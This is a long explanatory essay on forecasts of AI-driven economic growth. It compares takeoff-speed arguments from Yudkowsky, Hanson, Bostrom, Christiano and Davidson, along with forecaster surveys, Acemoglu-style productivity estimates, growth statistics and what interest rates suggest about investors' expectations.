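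Yudkowsky compares the outside view to an error that the economist Robert Lucas identified in the 1970s. A government can't safely predict the effects of a new policy from patterns it saw under the old one, because the new policy changes the behaviour that produced them. He therefore wants each side to write down its curve for returns on thinking and say which past observations the curve rules out.

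Past cases are hard to convert into such a curve. In chess, people's rankings seem to rise steadily with hours of study, while a program that mainly searches through possible moves needs many times more computing for each additional gain of similar size. Yudkowsky thinks people do better because they learn the regularities of the game. If so, the returns measured for one kind of thinking may be a poor guide to the returns for another.

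Researchers can now try to measure these returns for AI itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop within AI research doesn't yet sustain itself. This is evidence against the claim that an explosion is already under way, but Yudkowsky's argument requires high returns only after some later threshold.

### How a short lead could become decisive

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom cited Hanson's growth modes and noted that the world economy would double about every two weeks if another transition were as large as the last ones. He used this to show how unusual present growth is by historical standards, and said the case for taking machine intelligence seriously didn't depend on fitting curves to past growth.

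Bostrom focused mainly on the "takeoff", the passage from AI with little influence to AI with overwhelming influence. According to AI Impacts, a research group, he called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. He thought the leading project in a fast takeoff would probably finish before its nearest rival had started, while in a slow one many projects would advance together.

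The same growth forecast can therefore support a conclusion opposite to Hanson's. A company six months ahead of its nearest rival would be 1.4 times as capable if capability doubled every year, 64 times as capable if it doubled every month, and about 67 million times as capable if it doubled every week.

Hanson avoids this result by assuming that a lead lasts for a fixed fraction of a doubling time. If followers are always half a doubling time behind, the leader's advantage stays at a factor of about 1.4 however fast the economy grows. The disagreement is therefore about whether copying speeds up as growth does. AI could help followers imitate the leader, but less so if they first had to build chip factories or if the leader kept its methods secret.

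### Christiano's test

In 2018 Paul Christiano proposed a more precise definition of a slow takeoff, as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of 19% a year, so even in a slow takeoff the world economy would grow faster than it ever has.

In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano says the disagreement is mostly about what the world will be like before very powerful AI arrives. He expects somewhat weaker systems to have transformed the world by then. For example, he thinks AI that can raise growth to 50% a year should come years before AI that can raise it to 100%. A project that made a breakthrough would then have to compete with a world already full of capable AI.

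His reply to the chimpanzee argument is that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so a small change in what it selected for could produce a sudden gain in that ability. AI developers work on useful abilities from the start, which should leave fewer large gains to be had from one final change.

A smooth hyperbola passes the test if B is no higher than 2. Roodman's fit, with B at 0.55, passes easily. Output doubles in the four years from 12.6 to 8.6 years before the singularity, and the first one-year doubling doesn't start until 3.2 years before it.

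A new growth mode passes the test for a slow takeoff, in which output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one, only if it isn't too fast. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers the simple case in which AI output adds to human output and triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from producing as much as people to producing three times as much. Over the previous four years, AI output grew from almost nothing to equal human output. Together with some growth in human output, that had already doubled the total.

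The table shows how much output grows in the four years before the first one-year doubling starts. In the last three rows, the existing economy grows 3.5% a year.

| Path of world output | Growth over those four years | Passes the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola with B = 0.55 | 4.4-fold | Yes |
| New sector that triples every year | 2.2-fold | Yes |
| New mode that doubles every 2.3 weeks, with a transition as gradual as industry's in Hanson's fit | 1.4-fold | No |
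| New sector that doubles every month | 1.15-fold | No |

If the new sector simply adds to the old economy, the takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition as long as the sector's doubling time is at least about seven months. Hanson forecasts a doubling time of a week to a month, so by this definition he predicts a fast takeoff, even though he expects the whole economy to take part. The definition is not directly about who benefits, and a slow takeoff could still leave one company owning most of the new economy.

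AI Impacts asked whether history contains any precedent for failing the test, using longer periods in the same four-to-one ratio. Hanson's preferred fit suggests that farming was one. In that fit, output grew by only 8% in the 8,000 years before it first doubled within 2,000 years. Industry came much closer to passing, with output growing by 93% in the four centuries before it first doubled within a century. The farming result depends on the very uncertain population figures behind Hanson's curve, so it is weak evidence that such a jump could happen again.

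Christiano himself has put the chance of failing the test at about 30%. The test could fail even if AI improves smoothly. If far more powerful AI systems arrived less than four years after the first ones that could transform the economy, firms might not have time to put the earlier systems to use. His position therefore depends on quick adoption as well as gradual progress.

World output is growing far too slowly for either doubling to have begun. AI companies' revenue is tripling each year, which is close to the borderline for a new sector. But revenue isn't the same as additional output, and the tripling would have to continue until AI produced about as much as the rest of the economy.

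### From a fifth of the work to all of it

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimates how long the transition would take, from when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could do all of them.

In his model, described in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, AI becomes more capable as developers use more computing power for training and find better algorithms. Effective compute is the amount of computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If doing all the tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as doing a fifth of them, and developers increase effective compute tenfold each year, the transition lasts four years. That time is shorter if AI speeds up the research or attracts more investment along the way.

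*Davidson on takeoff speeds* reports that Davidson's central estimate for takeoff was about three years, with clearly superhuman AI within another year. The review compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but unsafe.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumed gap in effective compute, which nobody can measure in advance. It also assumes that more compute keeps bringing new abilities. The model's definition concerns what AI could do, not what firms use it for, so the estimate doesn't directly resolve Christiano's question. If the whole transition took three years, a four-year doubling of output could come first only if firms adopted the early systems quickly.

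It is unclear whether the period Davidson measures, which begins at 20%, has started. Anthropic's figure for AI's share of the company's research and development is higher, at 26%, but it covers a single company whose staff know AI unusually well, and it isn't weighted by the value of tasks in the wider economy.

### Electricity, computers and the internet

Sceptics point to the American record that Charles Jones emphasises, in which growth stayed near 2% a year as electricity, computers and the internet spread. If AI is a similar technology, there may be no sudden acceleration for one group to capture.

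The conclusions again depend largely on which cases each side chose. Hanson's list contains only events that sped up growth, so it can't show how often major inventions do so. The sceptics' list covers only the period since 1870, during which no invention sped up growth. By the same reasoning, someone in 1700 could have wrongly concluded from the printing press and the ocean-going ship that growth would stay near zero.

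In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano concedes that extending the long-run curve is speculative, but he thinks it is less speculative than assuming that the last 40 years of slowing growth will continue indefinitely. He thinks that assumption feels like common sense only because we have lived through those years. An Econlib writer agrees with Hanson that superintelligence would arrive gradually and in many places, if it came at all. The writer also doubts that a mind could get far by thinking about itself, because people learn more about the world from observation than from imagination.

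The sceptics' argument holds if AI, like earlier inventions, mostly makes human workers more productive. If AI can replace them, the American record since 1870 contains no comparable case.

The sceptics predicted the ordinary growth of 2025 and 2026, but it hardly counts against those who expect an acceleration, since none of them expected growth to jump while AI still needed people for most work. Growth that stayed near 3% even when AI did a large share of paid work would count against them.

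## What do forecasters expect, and what does the evidence so far show?

Growth statistics can't yet show who is right about AI, but researchers have asked people with different kinds of expertise for numerical forecasts.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records of predicting political and economic events. In one question, participants estimated the chance of a year with growth above 15% before 2100. The median superforecaster began at 5% and ended at 2.5%, while the median AI expert stayed at 25%. The institute later had 22 people who disagreed about AI's dangers discuss them at length, but that didn't bring the two sides together either.

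The participants had seen each other's arguments, so ignorance of the other side's case probably doesn't explain the tenfold gap. The superforecasters' record can't establish which group is right, because they earned it mostly on questions about the next year or so. The tournament also ended shortly before the release of ChatGPT, so its forecasts may no longer reflect either group's views.

### Fourteen forecasts in two clusters

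*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 forecasts published between March 2023 and September 2025 by banks, international organisations and researchers. In twelve of them, AI adds less than three percentage points to annual growth, and in most of those it adds less than one and a half. The other two are simulations in which growth reaches 18% and 30% a year.

The two high figures come from Korinek and Suh's simulation and from GATE, the Epoch AI model that Potlogea and Ho used. Both describe economies in which machines eventually do all or nearly all tasks. Most of the other forecasts estimate how much AI like today's could add as firms adopt it. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) explain the gap similarly in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, writing that AI researchers expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost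 any intellectual task a person can, while most economists don't.

The low forecasts are less independent than they seem. A study for the European Central Bank and another by the International Monetary Fund both use a formula from Daron Acemoglu's 2024 paper. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, takes one of its main inputs from the same study that Acemoglu used. The Bank for International Settlements assumed that AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth, based on two earlier forecasts, instead of making its own estimate. It then calculated the effect on output and inflation.

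AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the gap between the highest and lowest forecasts at nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035. The highest forecast is weaker than it looks, because Ege Erdil, lead author of the GATE paper, doesn't fully trust the model. He has said that he doesn't personally expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years, and he thinks such growth would take longer to arrive.

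GATE also calculates that the optimal investment in AI in 2025 would have been about $25 trillion, roughly a fifth of world output. According to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Karger and colleagues, five of the largest American technology companies together invested $448 billion that year, not all of it in AI. Either investors are missing an enormous opportunity, or the model leaves out much of what holds them back, such as doubt about whether the investment would pay off.

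### One formula, very different inputs

Acemoglu's formula estimates how much AI raises total factor productivity (TFP) by multiplying four numbers:

TFP gain = share of tasks AI could help with × share of those that are profitable to automate × cost saving per task × labour's share of income

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in 2024 and estimated a gain ten times as large. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the inputs to both estimates with those behind Anthropic's scenarios, which Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and three colleagues worked out.

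| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Anthropic, modest | Anthropic, middle | Anthropic, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could help with | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those automated | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving per task | 27% | 40% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Labour's share of income | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Total TFP gain | 0.66% in 10 years | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.7% in 6 years | 3.1% in 6 years | 13.4% in 6 years |
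| Gain per year, in percentage points | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 2.10 |

(Anthropic's team expresses cost savings as logarithms, which the table converts to percentages. Multiplying the percentages therefore gives somewhat smaller gains than the ones shown.)

The tenfold difference between Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's comes from different but defensible choices for three inputs, which are multiplied together. Aghion and Bunel's first input is three times his, their second is about twice his, and their third is one and a half times his.

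Acemoglu's 23% comes from a study of computer vision, which may be a poor guide to systems that write and program. He also thinks the early evidence overstates AI's gains because it comes from tasks that are easy to learn, so he lowers his estimate further. Aghion and Bunel's second method compares AI with earlier technologies instead of using the formula. If AI matches the effect of electricity in Europe in the 1920s, it adds 1.3 percentage points a year. If it matches the effect of digital technology in the United States around 2000, it adds 0.8.

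The formula can't produce explosive growth with any inputs. Even if AI could do every task, firms automated them all, and each then cost nothing, Aghion and Bunel's version would give a gain of 57%, or 4.6% a year over ten years. The formula is an approximation for small changes, and it leaves out AI's effects on the pace of research and the amount of labour available. Acemoglu's low estimate is therefore a claim about the next ten years of adoption, not evidence against the growth models in which machines replace workers and researchers.

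Even in Anthropic's extreme scenario, where output in 2030 is 32% higher than it would be without AI, higher TFP accounts for less than half of the increase. The rest has to come from more capital and labour.

### Do forecasters disagree about AI or about economics?

Cunningham concluded from his list that forecasters disagree mainly about how quickly AI will improve, and much less about what capable AI would do to the economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues tested this by asking 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public to forecast growth for the same levels of AI progress. The survey took about eight hours to complete.

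It described three possible levels of AI ability at the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, can compress years of research into months or days, and can control robots in any home or factory.

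AI counted as able to do a task only if it could do it as cheaply and reliably as a person. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The table shows each group's median forecast of annual US growth.

| | 2025–29 | 2025–29, if AI progress is rapid | 2045–49 | 2045–49, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
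| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expects annual growth of only 3.5% nearly twenty years after AI overtakes people at most tasks. The United States last sustained that rate for a decade in the 1990s.

Slow adoption is their main explanation. Many economists pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expects generative AI to assist with only 24% of work hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050. Others mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population, trade wars, and the possibility that many people would stop working.

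They are much less certain about growth in the rapid scenario than the medians suggest. Their 80% range for the late 2040s runs from 1% to 7%, which leaves a one-in-ten chance of higher growth. They give the scenario itself only a 14% chance, so the probability that it happens and growth exceeds 7% is about 1.4%. AI experts consider extreme growth more likely. If progress is rapid, their combined forecasts give at least a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect major scientific breakthroughs, and Karger and colleagues report that some doubted whether US GDP would still be a useful measure in such a world.

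Karger and colleagues broke down the spread in economists' growth forecasts for 2030. More than 80% of it came from each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement about growth under the same AI scenario accounted for 16%, and disagreement about which scenario would happen accounted for only 0.3%. This suggests that economists disagree far more about how the economy would respond to AI than about how AI will develop.

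This doesn't quite refute Cunningham, because he was comparing published forecasts, and the two highest do assume far more capable AI than the rest. But the survey shows that economists who agreed about AI would still disagree about growth. The scenarios were broad, so two people could both picture "rapid" progress and have different AI capabilities in mind. Karger and colleagues accept that some of the 16% may be disagreement about AI.

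The survey has other weaknesses. Only 3% of the experts invited completed it. The website displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have drawn answers towards them. The questions asked for five-year averages, which can hide a sudden jump. For example, four years of 2.5% growth followed by one year of 15% growth give an average of only 5%.

A separate panel surveyed in February 2026 gave the rapid scenario a higher probability but made similar economic forecasts. This again suggests that news about AI's abilities does little to change people's views about growth.

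### Precedents and a bet

Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate, features the same kind of disagreement. Tamay Besiroglu thinks explosive growth is likely if AI can replace workers, while the economist Matt Clancy is sceptical. Clancy saw good reason to give explosive growth some chance, because growth had accelerated sharply before and East Asian economies had sometimes reached double-digit growth. But he noted that people don't usually attribute any of those episodes to a sudden influx of intelligence, and he shared the sceptics' view that earlier transformative technologies are a reason for doubt.

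The East Asian cases are a weak precedent for the world as a whole, because those countries grew quickly partly by adopting technology that already existed elsewhere.

Past cases like these can't settle the question, but a bet by the economist Benjamin Moll will test some of the forecasts. Moll bet that US output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. If he loses, it will be very hard to maintain that AI is an ordinary technology. A win will be evidence against Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast of 30% a year or more in the coming decade, but much weaker evidence against Dario Amodei's forecast of 10–15%. Moll would win even if growth reached 12%, which would be a greater acceleration than almost any economist expects.

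### What growth statistics can show so far

Neither US growth nor TFP growth has been unusual recently. They averaged about 2.4% and 1% a year over a recent five-year period, according to the figures Karger and colleagues gave their respondents.

The absence of a jump in output per hour is roughly what we should expect given how little people were using AI. The survey's starting estimate is that generative AI assisted with 3.35% of American work hours in 2024. If it had made people 50% more productive in those hours, total output per hour would have risen by less than 2%, and probably over several years. The absence of a jump is therefore compatible with almost every forecast, including the most extreme ones.

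Growth figures also vary for reasons unrelated to AI. If those reasons typically move annual TFP growth up or down by one percentage point, Aghion and Bunel's extra 0.68 points would take about nine years to detect clearly, and Acemoglu's 0.07 points would take about 800. The 2.1 points in Anthropic's extreme scenario would be detectable within a year or so. Economists could therefore detect a dramatic acceleration quickly, but they can't use growth figures to distinguish between modest forecasts until much of the forecast period is over.

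American productivity has improved recently. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI's economic impact, and what the data actually shows* argues that AI is probably not the cause, because the improvement began well before most firms used it. It suggests that a shortage of workers led firms to invest in labour-saving equipment. The timing is good evidence that AI did not start the improvement, but AI could still be contributing to it now.

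### How much of growth is the AI building boom?

AI can also raise growth before it makes anyone more productive, because GDP includes the data centres that companies build for it. The five technology companies invested $448 billion in 2025, equal to about 1.5% of US GDP. For two reasons, this doesn't mean the investment added 1.5 percentage points to growth.

Investment adds to GDP growth only when it increases. If AI investment rises from 1% of GDP to 1.5%, it contributes about half a percentage point to growth that year. If it stays at 1.5% the next year, it contributes almost nothing. Imports must also be subtracted, since GDP measures what a country produces. If firms buy 60% of the additional equipment abroad, the first year's contribution falls to 0.2 points.

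Economists at Goldman Sachs argued that AI investment added little to US growth in 2025 because imports offset it. Morningstar disagrees, and calls it a myth that AI isn't a major contributor to growth. The answer matters for explaining GDP in 2025, but less for the long-run debate, because a building boom would look much the same in the statistics whether the data centres later transform the economy or turn out to be a waste of money.

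Estimates for the AI industry alone show much faster growth. According to the newsletter Import AI, a paper by economists at the University of Virginia, Anthropic and the Bank of Canada estimates that the American "AI economy" was worth about $250 billion in 2025. The economists calculate that it was growing by roughly 2,600% a year, or 27-fold, after adjusting for quality, so that a system that does more for the same price counts as more output. They say little of this growth shows up in GDP statistics.

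Some of the difference comes from how GDP is measured. If a bank buys AI services to process loans, GDP counts only the bank's final services to its customers, so the AI affects GDP only if those services grow or improve. The $250 billion is also less than 1% of the American economy.

The 27-fold increase measures how quickly AI services are becoming more plentiful, not how much people gain from them. If weak links hold back the rest of the economy, the AI industry could keep growing at this pace by its own measure while total output hardly changed. Even Coey, who criticises Jones and Tonetti for leaving too much out of their model, would have to explain why the increase has had so little visible effect so far. The most likely explanation for now is that few firms have reorganised their work around AI, so both sides can keep their earlier expectations.

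### What investors seem to expect

Investors have money at stake, so the prices they pay may reveal what they really believe. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that if investors expected AI to transform the economy soon, long-term interest rates would be much higher. (Halperin is also a co-author of the 2026 survey.)

People who expect to be far richer in twenty years have little reason to save today. They would rather spend now, so borrowers have to offer them more interest to change their minds. Economists often write this as

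real interest rate = impatience + θ × growth of consumption per person

The real rate is the interest rate after subtracting inflation. Impatience is how strongly people prefer to have things sooner, and θ measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to them as they get richer. When θ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. If impatience is 1% a year and θ is 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and expected growth of 30% gives a real rate of 31%.

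Chow and his co-authors add that fear of human extinction would also raise real interest rates, because people don't save for a future they don't expect to see. We couldn't tell from high rates whether investors expected explosive growth or extinction, but low rates would suggest that they expected neither. In 2025 the US government could borrow for thirty years at about 2.5% above inflation, so most investors evidently didn't expect either within that time.

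But long-term interest rates are a poor measure of whether investors expect a boom, unless they are nearly certain of it. Suppose investors think growth per person will either stay at 2% or jump to 30% after ten years. A bond that pays out in thirty years is almost worthless to them if the boom happens, since they will already be very rich. Its price therefore depends almost entirely on the chance that the boom doesn't happen.

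| Chance of a boom | Real interest rate on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% |
| 25% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10.6% |
| 100% | 21.7% |

A 25% chance of explosive growth, which is what AI experts estimated in 2022, adds only one percentage point to interest rates. Nobody knows to within one point what rates would be without AI, so bond yields can't be used to tell whether investors share that estimate or dismiss explosive growth. Yields do count against the idea that investors think a boom within the next decade or so is likely.

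The argument also holds only if the people whose saving helps set interest rates would share in the boom. If a few companies captured most of the gains, everyone else would have no reason to save less. People who feared that AI would take their jobs might save more, which would push rates down. Investors may also not have thought hard about AI. The few who have could bet against long-term bonds, but they might lose money for years before the bet paid off, so they may not be able to move the price.

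A rise in rates would be almost as hard to interpret. The real rate on thirty-year US government bonds was below zero in 2021 and had risen by more than two and a half percentage points by 2025. Based on the figures in the table, a rise of that size could mean investors had come to see a boom as more likely than not. But central banks raised their own rates sharply in those years to fight inflation, and governments borrowed heavily, which would have pushed long-term rates up even without AI.
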